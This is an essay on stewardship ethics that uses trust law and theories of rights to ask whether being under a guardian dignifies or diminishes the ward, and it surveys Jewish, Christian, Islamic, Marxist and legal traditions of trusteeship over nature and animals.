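# Stewardship ethics and whether being under a guardian dignifies or diminishes the guarded

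## What a steward owes, and to whom

Stewardship ethics is the view that people with power over land, animals or other living things hold that power on another's behalf and must answer for how they use it. The idea is old in religious teaching about creation and newer in environmental policy and law. People also hold this kind of power over other people. Governments have called themselves guardians of whole nations, courts appoint guardians for adults they judge unable to run their own affairs, and parents decide for their children until the children grow up. A few writers now ask whether humanity could come under the guardianship of machines far more capable than itself.

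Stewardship restrains the guardian, but it leaves open whether being guarded dignifies or diminishes the person or thing under guard. Having a guardian may show that a ward, as lawyers call a guarded person, matters so much that others must answer for how she is treated. Or it may mean that she depends on the guardian's goodwill and is comfortable only while it lasts. Much depends on whom the steward owes his duties to, and trust law is the easiest place to see why.

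### The child and the painting

A trust is a legal arrangement involving a founder, a trustee, a beneficiary and the entrusted property. The founder gives up the property and sets the terms for its use. The trustee takes it and manages it on those terms for the beneficiary's sake.

Suppose a grandmother leaves a fund and a painting in trust for her six-year-old granddaughter until the girl turns 25, with the family's lawyer as trustee. The lawyer must invest the fund sensibly and keep the painting dry and insured. If he hangs it over a radiator and the paint flakes off, he has failed in a duty and a court can make him pay. The complaint belongs to the girl, though an adult must bring it in her name while she is a minor. Nobody has wronged the painting, although it was damaged. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, made the same distinction about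 ordinary ownership: a person may have a duty to an owner to treat his property well, "but of course no duty to the property itself".

A lawyer who holds a painting in trust for a girl owes his duty to the girl, even though the duty concerns the painting. The quality of care doesn't show who is owed the duty, since the painting may sit in a climate-controlled room while the girl gets a modest allowance. Similarly, when someone says a forest is "held in trust", the foresters might owe their duty to the forest itself or to someone else for whom they look after it. A visitor couldn't tell which from how well they cared for the forest.

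Breaking any duty may be wrong, but breaking a duty owed to someone also wrongs them, and normally calls for an apology and compensation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains. A rich man who gives nothing to charity may act badly without wronging any particular poor person. The philosopher Nicolas Cornell has argued, however, that a person who overhears a lie, acts on it and comes to harm has been wronged, even though the liar owed the truth to somebody else. If he is right, a lawyer who starved a dog left in the same trust might wrong the dog as well as the girl, whatever the grandmother's terms said. The argument could not apply to the painting, because it has no life that can go badly.

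### Hohfeld's four relations

Saying that the girl "has rights" is still too vague, because the word covers several different relations between her and the lawyer. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, separated these relations in 1913. Each pairs something one party has with something the other has.

| Relation | Definition | What the other party has | In the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it | A duty | The girl has a claim that the lawyer keep the painting dry |
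| Privilege | A has a privilege to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it | No claim | If the terms let the lawyer hang the painting in his office, the girl has no claim that he take it down |
| Power | A has a power if and only if A can change A's own or someone else's claims, duties and other relations | A liability | The lawyer can sell shares from the fund and so pass them to a buyer |
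| Immunity | B has an immunity if and only if A lacks the ability to change B's claims, duties and other relations | A disability | The lawyer cannot move the date from her 25th birthday to her 40th |

The immunity is much of what separates a trustee from an owner. An owner who planned to give the girl the money could change his mind on the morning of her birthday, but the lawyer cannot, and any paper he signed to the contrary would have no effect. When she turns 25, she gains the power to sell the painting or give it away and, unless some other law protects it, the privilege to burn it.

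The Stanford Encyclopedia also sorts the four relations by whose conduct they concern. Privileges and powers are "active" rights, which cover what the holder herself may do, while claims and immunities are "passive" rights, which cover what others may do to her. Guardianship mostly removes the active rights, so a ward can have a full set of claims and immunities and still be unable to sign for a parcel.

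### Rights for someone who cannot use them

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone under a guardian can have rights at all, because two old accounts of what rights are for give opposite answers.

H. L. A. Hart, the best-known modern defender of the will theory, held that a right makes its holder "a small scale sovereign" who controls another person's duty and can insist on it, waive it or cancel it. Someone who has been promised something, for example, has a right because she can release the promisor. People do value this control, but wards often can't exercise it. A six-year-old cannot release her lawyer from his duties, so on a strict reading of the theory she has no right against him. Infants, animals and adults in a coma would have no rights against anyone, not even a right not to be tortured. Neil MacCormick pressed this objection in a 1976 paper on children's rights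 as a test case for theories of rights, which appears in Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992). He added that nobody can waive some of the most important rights, such as the right not to be a slave.

Will theorists can answer that a parent or guardian exercises the control for the child. But they then have to explain why the control counts as the child's when someone else exercises it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they struggle to do so without circular reasoning. The answer is most awkward when the guardian also owes the duty. If the lawyer could waive the girl's claims against himself, those claims would not protect her from him.

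According to Joseph Raz's interest theory, a being has a right if it can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is reason enough to hold somebody else to a duty. The girl's need for money to live on when she grows up is such a reason, so she already has a right at six, even if she has never heard of the trust. An adult in a coma can also have rights under this theory, but the painting can't, because it has no well-being.

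The interest theory also has a problem, because the person with the interest is not always the person with the right. A man may have a great interest in the lottery company paying out on his wife's winning ticket, but the right to the payment is hers. Parents in some countries have a right to child benefit payments from the state, though it is the child's interest that justifies them. A guardian can likewise hold a right that exists for the ward's sake, and the ward then depends on the guardian to pass the benefit on.

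Roughly, if a ward can neither waive nor enforce anything, will theorists must either say that she has no rights or find a representative whose control counts as hers. Interest theorists can say that she has rights, but somebody has to judge what her well-being requires, and if the guardian is the judge, he decides what his own duty requires. Either way, she needs a third person who can speak for her. Feinberg allowed for this when he wrote that only the holder of a right, or someone speaking in the holder's name, can make claim to what it covers.

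Gopal Sreenivasan's hybrid of the two accounts suits guardianship rather well. He argues that a claim-right gives its holder as much control over another's duty as serves her interests. The girl might have almost no control at six but a good deal at 17, and a lawyer who still treated her as a six-year-old would then be withholding control that was hers.

### Nowheresville

Feinberg invented a society called Nowheresville to test whether it matters that a well-treated ward has a claim to that treatment. He first made its people as benevolent, compassionate and sympathetic as possible. Then he gave them duties, but only to obey the law or their consciences. Drivers in Nowheresville stop at red lights because the law requires it, and when two cars collide, neither driver has a grievance against the other. He also added the idea of desert. A master gives a good servant a bonus because it seems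 fitting, much as applause does after a good performance, but a servant who gets nothing has no cause for complaint.

Feinberg last added contracts, property and marriage to Nowheresville, under what he called a sovereign right-monopoly. People there make promises and incur real obligations, but they owe them all to God or a ruler rather than to one another. He took the model from Thomas Hobbes, whose sovereign has a duty to treat his subjects well but owes that duty to God alone. Feinberg quotes King David, who killed Uriah and then told God, "To Thee only have I sinned." On this view, David wronged God by killing Uriah but did not wrong Uriah himself.

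According to Feinberg, the people of Nowheresville lack the activity of claiming. When someone cheats or neglects them, they may resort to force or trickery, but it never occurs to them to demand what is theirs. He thought this deprived them of self-respect and much of their respect for each other. In one of his examples, a small boy who has kicked his brother will gladly apologise to his father but balks at apologising to his brother, because that would admit that his brother is someone he can wrong. Feinberg also suggested that human dignity may be no more than "the recognizable capacity to assert claims".

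The argument about self-respect is open to doubt. Pomona College's lecture notes *Claims and self-respect* object that the ability to criticise might be enough. A servant in Nowheresville could presumably still call his master's behaviour disgraceful, and think well of himself for saying so. That seems right about self-respect, but criticism does less for the servant's position than a claim would. The master can agree that he behaved badly and still owe the servant nothing, whereas a servant with a claim could tell him that he had wronged her and must put it right.

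### Power that nobody checks

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued for three decades that there is something wrong with having a master even when the master is kind, as Nowheresville's masters are. *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit, 1996) sets three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere (1) at all, (2) with impunity and at will, and (3) in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. It need not actually interfere. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), which applies this definition to the algorithms behind advertising and social media, illustrates it with a slave who does as he likes all day, but only by permission of a generally kind master who never steps in.

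In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these as interference. Some versions of his definition say "on an arbitrary basis" where the 1996 one says "with impunity and at will". By "arbitrary" he means that the power is unchecked, whether or not its holder uses it badly. He describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her speak freely at election time. In his terms, the worker has latitude but not liberty. His rough test for whether people have enough protection is whether they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

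Whether the lawyer dominates the girl depends on whether anyone can hold him to account. He has plenty of power over her choices, since he can refuse her the money for a particular school. If a court will hear her complaint and can overrule or replace him, he does not hold that power with impunity. Without a court, or an adult who would go to court for her, he dominates her even if she keeps every legal claim to what he owes her.

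Pettit's third condition limits who can be dominated. A newborn makes hardly any choices and a river makes none, so if the definition is read literally, it is hard to see how anyone could dominate them, however helpless they are. For the same reason, the complaint fits the girl better at 20 than at six.

Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit was answering in 2026, thinks the definition is far too broad. Almost any group of people could band together against a given person, so if the mere possibility of interference is enough, everybody is dominated all the time. Pettit replies that an existing agent who could interfere is different from one that might someday come into being. Neither position helps guardians much, because a guardian is an existing agent who knows what he can do, and his ward usually knows it too.

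### What guardianship can take away

People who complain that guardianship diminishes the ward may mean any of several harms, and evidence about one can be irrelevant to another.

They may mean lower status, which Kolodny argues is what people really object to in masters. A person can rank below another because the other has power over her, because she has less power over third parties, or because others give her less regard for no good reason. He thinks this inferiority exists only where those involved register it in some way, for instance when the stronger party welcomes the gap or the weaker one submits to it. It also holds only between individual human beings, so a river cannot be anybody's inferior. Kolodny thinks inequality does less harm, or none, when it is brief, easy to escape, or set within a deeper relationship of equals, and childhood is at least temporary.

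A guardian can leave a ward less capable without looking down on them. A woman of 24 who has never read a bank statement, because her lawyer read them all, will be worse at handling money than she would have been otherwise. Kind and competent guardians may well do more of this harm than careless ones, because they leave the ward less to do.

A steward can also wrong a ward by insulting her. *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation* (Gero, 2010) discusses Martin Luther King's demonstration in Birmingham, Alabama, in April 1963, which defied a court order forbidding him to demonstrate without a parade permit. Gero argues that the First Amendment gave King an immunity, meaning that no legislature could place him under a legal duty to give up his freedom of speech. On this view, the city's attempt to do so changed none of his rights, but it wronged him by denying the worth on which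 the immunity rested. Gero draws on Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who hold that an act can wrong a person by expressing the wrong attitude to her value, whether or not it damages that value. A lawyer who told the girl at 19 that she would never receive the money because women cannot manage it would have wronged her, even without changing the trust.

Many people use "dignity" to mean a worth that every human being has and that no treatment removes. A guardian cannot diminish a ward's dignity in this sense. He can only deny it or make others slower to acknowledge it, which is close to what Gero says about insult. Feinberg's dignity is a standing to make demands and have others recognise them, which a court order or an act of parliament can grant or take away. The first kind has the advantage of covering infants and people in comas, who assert nothing. But a guardian can sincerely affirm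 it without conceding anything, so a ward who is told that her dignity is safe has good reason to ask which kind he means.

### Four questions for any guardianship

Guardianships vary a great deal in their details. Four questions bring out most of what matters to a ward.

- Who appointed the guardian? The grandmother chose the lawyer and the girl had no say. A guardian tends to look first to whoever gave him the post, which is a comfort to the ward only if that party had her interests at heart.
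- Who can call the guardian to account? The ward needs standing, meaning the recognised capacity to bring a complaint before a body that can rule on it, or else a representative who has it. The representative has to be independent. If the lawyer were the only adult who could sue in the girl's name, her claims against him would be worth very little.
- Whose judgement of the ward's good prevails? At 20 she may want to sell shares from the fund to pay for a year at sea, and the lawyer may refuse for her own good as he sees it. That is paternalism. The terms might bind him to follow her wishes, oblige him to consult her, or leave the matter entirely to him.
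- How does the relationship end? This trust ends on a birthday, and the lawyer's opinion of her does not come into it. Had the grandmother written "when my trustee judges her ready", he could have kept the fund for life and been sincere every year about why.

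## Religious and secular traditions of trusteeship over nature

Religious and legal writers have long described people as trustees of land and animals. They usually say who the trustee is, and often who appointed the trustee, but they are vaguer about the beneficiary. Most Jewish, Christian and secular writers have treated nature as the property held in trust rather than as the beneficiary, though some biblical passages and a good deal of Islamic law suggest that nature is a beneficiary.

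### Genesis and Leviticus

In Genesis 1:26-28, God makes man and woman in his image and tells them to fill the earth, "subdue it" and "have dominion" over fish, birds and every other living thing that moves. The Hebrew verb translated as "subdue" is harsh, and biblical writers also use it for conquering a country. God then gives plants as food to humans and animals alike, so this dominion does not yet permit killing for meat. In Genesis 2:15, God puts the first man in the garden of Eden "to till it and keep it". The Hebrew verb for "till" can also mean "serve", and the verb for "keep" can mean "guard".

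God doesn't call anyone a steward in either chapter, but he gives the orders and punishes Adam and Eve when they break one, so they clearly answer to him. It is harder to say for whose sake Adam keeps the garden. The garden feeds him, and God walks in it in the evening, but nothing in the story suggests that Adam owes the trees anything.

Leviticus 25 is closer to property law. In verse 23 God forbids the Israelites to sell land permanently, "for the land is mine", and calls them his tenants. A family that sold its fields out of poverty got them back in the jubilee, which came every fiftieth year, so a buyer was paying only for the harvests until then. In Hohfeld's terms, the Israelites lacked the power to sell land permanently, and a poor family had an immunity against losing it for good. The Israelites answer to God for the land, and poor families and their children benefit.

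The land also gets a rest every seventh year, when it must lie fallow and whatever grows by itself may feed the household, its livestock and wild animals. If the Israelites ignore these sabbaths, God warns in the next chapter, he will drive them out and the land will have its missed years of rest while they are gone. On Raz's account of rights, nobody can owe a field rest, because a field has no well-being, although the warning sounds as if God would be collecting a debt on the land's behalf. The wild animals that feed there could hold a claim, but they come last in the list of those who may eat.

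Readers have sometimes treated animals as objects entrusted to people, even where a religious rule seems to benefit the animals themselves. Deuteronomy 25:4 forbids a farmer to muzzle an ox while it treads out the grain, which looks like a kindness to the ox. In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul cited the rule to argue that preachers deserve to be paid. He asked whether God was really concerned about oxen, and answered that the rule was there for people's sake.

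Some American politicians have found a right of private property in Genesis. Van Houtan and Northcott (2010), in their *Introduction* to the essay collection *Diversity and Dominion*, describe conservatives who attacked the Clean Air and Endangered Species Acts for interfering with a God-given right to create wealth and enjoy one's property. Van Houtan and Northcott object that this reading leaves out the Hebrew prophets' demand for justice under God's covenant. It also conflicts with Leviticus, where landowners are God's tenants and cannot sell the land permanently.

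### Calvin and Hale

In his 1554 commentary on Genesis, the Protestant reformer John Calvin turned Genesis 2:15 into a rule for landowners. He wrote that God gave Adam custody of the garden on condition that people use what they have frugally and take care of what remains. A man with a field may take its yearly crop, but he must not damage the soil through neglect, and he should try to hand the field on in the same condition or better. Calvin wanted everyone to regard himself as "the steward of God in all things which he possesses". This steward is accountable to God, and those who farm the field after him benefit from his care.

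Sir Matthew Hale, Lord Chief Justice of England, gave the idea of trusteeship over nature its best-known legal form in *The primitive origination of mankind* (1677). He pictured the lower world as a farm owned by God, with man as his viceroy and bailiff. The bailiff restrains the fierce animals, protects the tame and useful ones, and keeps the land beautiful and fruitful. This is a landlord's view of nature, and it offers little protection to animals like the wolf.

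Hale also wrote an account of his own stewardship, a devotional essay called "The Great Audit". *Sir Matthew Hale and the moral law of stewardship*, by the literary scholar Erin Drew (2016), shows how thoroughly he thought about his duties as a lawyer would. Hale imagines God calling him to account for everything he has held, as the master does in the parable of the talents. He reports that he received God's creatures "under a Trust" and kept to its limits and purposes. Without a law of justice, prudence and moderation, he says, people would be "Tyrants, not Lords". He applied this thinking even to meals, where any excess in food or drink threatened to put him in arrears to God. Shortened versions of the essay sold as a pamphlet from the 1690s to the 1790s, and the part about creatures filled about five of its 25 pages.

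Drew thinks that for Hale the main purpose of this law was to extend justice and happiness to each creature, which would make animals beneficiaries. Hale does say that cruelty to animals breaches both the trust and "that Justice that is due from Men". But he never quite says that the justice is due to the animals. He treats his extra meals as a debt to God, and no creature testifies at the audit. Hale is in much the same position as King David in Feinberg's example. He could wrong God by starving a horse, but it isn't clear that he could also wrong the horse.

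### White's charge and the age of the idea

Stewardship became the standard Christian answer to environmental criticism after 1967, when Lynn White Jr, an American historian of medieval technology, blamed Christianity for what he called the "ecologic crisis". As the theologian Andrew Village (2021) summarises in *Stewardship*, White argued that Western societies combined science and technology to gain power over nature only in the nineteenth century, but used that power with an attitude inherited from medieval Christianity. In White's account, people who read that God had given them dominion came to see themselves as separate from other creatures, which made it easier to prosper at those creatures' expense. He held up St Francis of Assisi as a Christian alternative, because Francis replaced human monarchy with a democracy of creatures.

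Some Christians have read dominion as permission to kill animals. The Kirby Laing Centre (2021), a Christian research centre, retells the writer Gavin Maxwell's 1963 account of a Church of Scotland minister who shot two otter cubs he saw playing on the shore. When Maxwell protested, the minister replied that the Lord had given man dominion over the animals.

Theologians who wanted to keep Genesis replied that people had misunderstood their role. God made them to look after creation for him and would hold them responsible for damage. In 2009 Village and Sylvia Baker surveyed churchgoers. Those who took Genesis literally tended to hold a stronger dominion view and to worry less about the environment, which made them less willing to make sacrifices for it, much as White would have predicted. But they were also more likely to believe in stewardship, the belief most closely tied to environmental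 concern. The survey can't show that this belief produced the concern, since people who already worried about the environment may simply have liked the word "stewardship".

The Australian philosopher John Passmore thought the reply rested on weak history. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), he argued that most Christian thinkers had believed nature existed for human use, an attitude he traced more to Greek and Stoic philosophy than to the Hebrew Bible. He found only a minor tradition of stewardship, with roots among the Neoplatonist philosophers of the Roman Empire. New Testament writers who mention God's stewards generally mean people in charge of the church. Passmore's clearest Christian example of stewardship over nature was Hale, in the seventeenth century.

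Robin Attfield, a British philosopher, disagreed in *The Ethics of Environmental Concern* (1983). He argued that dominion carried duties from the start, because the kings of ancient Israel answered to God for how they ruled. He found the same attitude in church fathers such as Basil and Ambrose, and among Benedictine monks who improved the land they farmed. Calvin's commentary also came more than a century before Hale's book. The biblical scholar Richard Bauckham, whom Village cites, holds however that the idea arose in the early modern period, as people gained more control over nature.

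Passmore and Attfield were partly looking for different things. Attfield looked for people who expected to answer to God for their use of the earth, and he found many. The idea that humanity manages the whole natural world does seem to be late, as Passmore said. Neither finding shows that nature is the beneficiary, because a monk can answer to God for a forest just as the lawyer answers to the girl for her painting. The philosopher Clare Palmer has objected that stewardship leaves humans at the centre in any case.

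Pope Francis made the reply to White part of Catholic teaching in his encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015). In section 67 he denies that Genesis licenses unbridled exploitation, explains "keeping" the garden as protecting and preserving it, and quotes the verse in Leviticus about God's ownership. Each community may take what it needs from the earth but must keep it fruitful for coming generations. In section 116 he concedes that Christians often passed on a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world", and says that dominion properly means responsible stewardship. God remains the owner in both passages, and future people are the heirs. Francis adds in section 69 that other living beings have a value of their own in God's eyes. He grants them more than Hale did, but something can have great value of its own, as a painting may, without having any claims.

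Village, an ornithologist before he became a theologian, raises a practical difficulty for anyone who would make nature the beneficiary. He began studying kestrels in southern Scotland in the late 1970s, when young conifer plantations were full of the voles they eat. When he went back in 2018, the trees had matured, buzzards and goshawks were doing well, and kestrels had become scarce. The hills had been bare sheep country before the plantations, and oak woods before the sheep. A steward serving nature there would have to decide which animals to serve. Human trustees also often have beneficiaries with conflicting interests, but the founder's terms usually specify how to divide the fund. Village points out that God has not made clear what sort of planet his stewards should hand on.

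### The trust that the mountains refused

Muslim writers have built an environmental ethics from similar ideas. In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth. They ask why he would put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood, and he answers by teaching Adam the names of things, which the angels do not know. Many translators render *khalifa* as "vicegerent", a deputy who rules for someone else. Muslim environmentalists now rally around the idea that humanity is God's vicegerent and therefore the steward of nature, according to the journal Critical Muslim.

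The word *khalifa* does not clearly mean "steward". Some translators render its plural in Qur'an 6:165 as "successors", and a successor may come after somebody without holding an office on his behalf. Early commentators who took *khalifa* to mean a ruler were writing under the caliphs, who held that title. The environmental reading is more recent. Al-Sehlawi, in *Revisiting Khilāfah (Stewardship) in the Age of Environmentalism*, traces its prominence to the environmental crisis and to scholars' efforts to defend Islam after critics extended the charge against Christianity to the other monotheistic religions.

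In Qur'an 33:72, God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse out of fear. Humans, described there as unjust and ignorant, then accept it. In Genesis, by contrast, God gives Adam the garden to tend without asking whether he wants it.

*Al Mizan*, a covenant on the environment that Muslim scholars produced with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), describes the trust humans accepted as moral accountability to God for their beliefs, intentions and actions, with the reward and punishment that follow. On this reading, people accepted God's judgment of their whole lives, including how they treat the earth, and not just the task of looking after it. More than 300 Islamic institutions and international partners received the first draft, according to UNEP, and WardheerNews reported the launch at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi on 27 February 2024.

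The drafters go further than Francis. They write that all created beings have rights, and that God has nowhere indicated that other creatures exist only, or even mainly, to serve people. They quote the fourteenth-century thinker Ibn Taymiyya, who held that the verses about God creating things for the children of Adam describe how people benefit from those things, and that God has other and greater purposes for them. They also call each person a shepherd who will have to answer for his flock. But the shepherd answers to God, and the drafters derive each creature's worth from God having made it. The Arabic word *haqq*, which they translate as "rights", also means what is due, so listing an animal's *haqq* does not necessarily establish who could complain if the animal were denied it.

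The legal scholar Deborah Scolart (2026), in *The Legal Status of Animals in Islamic Law*, finds that writers who start from the *khalifa* generally place humans above the rest of creation. They hold that people may benefit from creation only as trustees, or by usufruct, a right to use someone else's property and take its produce without damaging it. But they also hold that God has put the natural world at humanity's service.

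### Trusts without God

Karl Marx also used the idea of usufruct. In the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, he predicted that private ownership of the earth would one day look as absurd as one person's ownership of another. He wrote that even all existing societies together do not own the earth but only possess and use it, and that they must leave it improved for later generations as *boni patres familias*, good heads of a household. Roman lawyers expected the same standard of care from someone with the use of another's land or flock. Marx's rule is very close to Calvin's, but it has no God who entrusts the earth to people and holds them to account, and Marx named nobody who could enforce the duty for people not yet born.

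Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, proposed a "planetary trust" in a 1984 article and developed the idea in her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Under her proposal, each generation holds the earth's natural and cultural resources in trust for later generations and is also a beneficiary of the trust its ancestors kept. It must pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, give its own members fair access to what it inherited, and preserve the variety of resources so that its descendants have options. Brown Weiss assigned the resulting rights to generations as groups, because nobody can yet say which future individuals would hold them, and suggested appointing someone to represent future generations.

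In this scheme, the living generation decides how much of the fund to spend on itself, a conflict of interest that courts watch closely in an ordinary trust. It also owes all its duties to human beings, so a rare orchid matters chiefly because a descendant might want it.

American courts have enforced a narrower trust for more than a century. Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds certain waters and the land beneath them for the public and cannot dispose of them like ordinary property. Lawyers often give Hale some credit for the doctrine because he wrote a treatise on rights in the sea. Drew notes that scholars dispute whether the treatise bears on American law and whether Hale was describing a public trust at all.

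The leading case on the public trust doctrine began in 1869, when the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along the Chicago waterfront. The legislature repealed the grant in 1873, and in 1892 the US Supreme Court upheld the repeal by four votes to three. Justice Stephen Field held that Illinois owned the lake bed in trust for its people, so that they could sail, trade and fish there, and that it therefore had no legal power to give up control of the whole harbour to a private company, a lack of power that Hohfeld would call a "disability".

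California's Supreme Court extended the public trust doctrine to ecology in 1983. Los Angeles had been diverting streams that feed Mono Lake since the 1940s, and the lake had sunk so far that coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested. The court ruled that the state had to consider the public trust when it allowed such diversions, and could reconsider old ones. It also ruled that the trust protected the lake's scenery and wildlife as well as boating and fishing, and that any member of the public could sue. In 1994 the state's water board limited the diversions so that the lake could rise. The gulls benefited, but the right belonged to the people of California, so in law the loss of the gulls' chicks would have injured the people, not the gulls.

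Twenty-one young people asked for much more in *Juliana v. United States*, filed in a federal court in Oregon in 2015. They argued that the government, by promoting fossil fuels, had broken its duty as trustee of the atmosphere and violated their constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. The climate scientist James Hansen joined the suit as guardian for future generations. In January 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that the young people had suffered real injuries, but ruled by two votes to one that they lacked standing, because no federal court could order the sweeping plan they wanted. The trial judge, who was sympathetic to them, let them amend their complaint, but in May 2024 the appeals court ordered her to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, and the suit ended after nearly ten years without a trial.

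Who owes what to whom varies less across these traditions than their theology does:

| Tradition | Who entrusts | Who answers, and to whom | For whose sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leviticus 25 | God, as owner | The Israelites, to God | Poor families and their heirs, and to some extent animals |
| Calvin | God | Everyone who possesses anything, to God | Those who hold the land later |
| Hale | God | Humanity, to God | God's purposes, human needs and perhaps the creatures |
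| *Laudato si'* | God | Humanity, to God | Coming generations, though creatures have their own value |
| The UNEP covenant | God | Each person, to God | All creatures, as God's own |
| Marx | Nobody | Societies, to nobody in particular | Later generations |
| Brown Weiss | Earlier generations | Each generation, to later ones | Human generations |
| Public trust doctrine | The law | The state, to its people through the courts | The people |

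### Animals as parties

The covenant in Genesis 9 is the best biblical evidence that animals can be more than objects entrusted to humans. After the flood, God makes a covenant with Noah, his descendants and every living creature that came out of the ark, and promises never to destroy the earth by flood again. If a promise gives its recipients a claim, the animals have a claim against God, but not against Noah, who promises them nothing. A few verses earlier, God has told Noah that every animal will fear him and that he may now eat them. God also holds animals accountable to him, saying that he will demand a reckoning from any that kills a human being.

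The University of Exeter's *Alternatives to stewardship* sets out other passages that Bauckham points to. He wants to keep stewardship but balance it with a "community of creation", in which humans are fellow creatures of everything else. (Māori guardianship also starts from kinship, with a river.) In Psalm 148 the psalmist calls on sea monsters, hail, cedars and cattle to praise God. When Job complains of his sufferings, God replies with a long account of the wonders of creation and asks whether he knows when the mountain goats give birth. Bauckham takes such passages to imply that all creatures have intrinsic value, and they do make it hard to believe that God created everything for people. But the goats are not beneficiaries of a human trust, because God has not made Job responsible for them.

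In Qur'an 6:38, God describes every animal on the earth and every bird as belonging to communities like human ones. The UNEP covenant concludes that people owe animals compassion and care, and it retells a saying of Muhammad about an earlier prophet who had a whole anthill burned after one ant stung him. God rebuked the prophet for responding to one ant's sting by destroying an entire community that proclaimed God's glory. God's stated reason is partly about himself, since the ants were praising him. But one would make the same complaint against a general who burned a village for one man's crime, and it would be natural to say the general had wronged the villagers.

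Ibn Abd al-Salam, a thirteenth-century jurist, was more specific, listing the "rights of animals and beasts over human beings" (translated by Abu Amina Elias in *Scholars on Animals*, 2012). He says people must feed their animals properly, even when they are too old or ill to be useful, and bring males and females together at mating time. They must not overload their animals, pen them with others that would bite or gore them, or slaughter the young in front of the older ones. An owner who was only protecting his property would have no reason to feed a donkey that can no longer work, so this duty at least seems to exist for the donkey's sake. The list also includes a right to proper slaughter, so it does not include a right to life.

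Tlili (2016), in *A Pro-Animal Ethic*, argues that Muslim jurists recognised claims that belonged to animals themselves. Domestic animals had *hurma*, or inviolability, partly because they were property and harming them harmed the owner. They also had a personal *hurma*, consisting of claims against their owners and the whole Muslim community. The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi distinguished the two using a case from war. An enemy's property rights lapse, so his cattle are no longer protected as property, but their personal *hurma* remains. A Muslim army therefore may not harm them, even if it fears that sparing them will give the enemy an advantage.

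Muslim jurists set out owners' duties to their animals in some detail. A cow's milk belonged to her calf, and her owner could take only the surplus. If a sheep swallowed a jewel worth more than itself, the owner could not kill it to get the jewel back, because only food justified killing. Three of the four Sunni schools of law made the owner's duty of care enforceable, while the Hanafi school held that owners would answer for it only in the afterlife. According to al-Sawi, a Maliki scholar who died in 1825, an owner who would not or could not feed her animals had to sell them or give them away. If nobody wanted them because they were old or blind, he held that the government should keep them at public expense.

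Scolart, by contrast, finds no basis in Islamic jurisprudence for treating animals as legal subjects, only rules about how people should behave towards them. The *muhtasib*, an official who supervised markets and public morals, could make owners feed and rest their animals. But the law generally treated an injury to an animal as a wrong to its owner.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Tlili asks whose interests the duties serve, and on the interest theory al-Mawardi's cattle do have rights. Scolart asks who counts as the injured party, and a will theorist would add that no animal could waive the duty or demand its performance. Unlike the gulls of Mono Lake, animals under the *muhtasib* had a public officer who had to see that they were treated properly, whether or not any human stood to gain. But if a careless carter broke a donkey's leg, the compensation went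 to the owner, who could use it to replace the animal.

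## The charge that stewardship is dominion under another name

Stewardship remains popular with churchgoers, but many scholars who study it have abandoned it. According to Simmons, in *What Christian Environmental Ethics Can Learn from Stewardship's Critics and Competitors*, two waves of criticism thoroughly discredited it among Christian ethicists. The critics suspect that a steward still rules over nature, only more gently than a conqueror. Village reports that the theologian Daniel Horan argued in 2018 that stewardship is not very different from dominion.

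The best-known attack is a 1992 essay by Clare Palmer. The geneticist R. J. Berry reprinted it in his collection *Environmental Stewardship* (2006), along with an attack by the scientist James Lovelock and a defence by Robin Attfield.

### Slaves and absent owners

Palmer objects to where the idea of stewardship comes from. Feudal landlords left slaves in charge of their estates, so she thinks the idea still carries a political message "of power and oppression" (quoted in the University of Exeter's *Criticisms of stewardship*). She also objects on theological grounds that if God has put humans in charge of his property, he looks like an absentee landlord.

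A parable in Luke's gospel shows what can go wrong on such an estate. A master puts a steward over his household to give the other servants their food. The steward decides the master will be away for a long time, beats the servants and gets drunk. The master then returns unexpectedly and punishes him savagely. The steward answers to the master, but the servants he beats can only wait for the master to come home.

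The usual reply is that a word's meaning can change. "Minister" is Latin for a servant, but it can now refer to the head of a government, as in "prime minister". The philosopher Jennifer Welchman developed this reply more fully in 2012, against critics who held that the history of stewardship makes it inherently sexist or human-centred. She traced how the concept had changed in recent use and argued that the standard criticisms do not apply to an up-to-date definition.

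Attfield rejects the picture of God as an absentee landlord. Bauckham (2010) also rejects it in *Bible and Ecology*, although he has doubts about stewardship. He concedes that some of its enthusiasts think God handed over the government of the world on the sixth day of creation and then rested. But he says that in the Bible, God never stops looking after his creatures, and people are supposed to care for them alongside him.

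These replies answer the objection to the word well enough. Believers and unbelievers both face the more practical worry of an absent owner. The grandmother's death would do her granddaughter little harm because a court could still hold the lawyer to account, but it would matter a great deal if only the grandmother could have done so.

### Property and resources

Palmer also objects that stewardship treats the natural world as a resource to manage for human benefit. The word has long been associated with money. American Protestants in the nineteenth century preached stewardship to persuade their members to give the church a share of their income, and Christian Scholar's Review's *Stewardship as an Environmental and Economic Ethic* notes that the idea still has some power in arguments about how Christians should use their possessions. People who know the word mainly from church fundraising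 may well think of forests as assets, like savings.

Matthew Hale's bailiff fits Palmer's description. Baumgartner (2018), in *Transformations of Stewardship in the Anthropocene*, notes that the bailiff also had to cut back "unprofitable" plants, and concludes that humanity was the main beneficiary. But he also quotes the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who takes the Jewish and Christian tradition to mean that God gave the world and its creatures intrinsic value by creating them or by declaring them good, whatever use people have for them.

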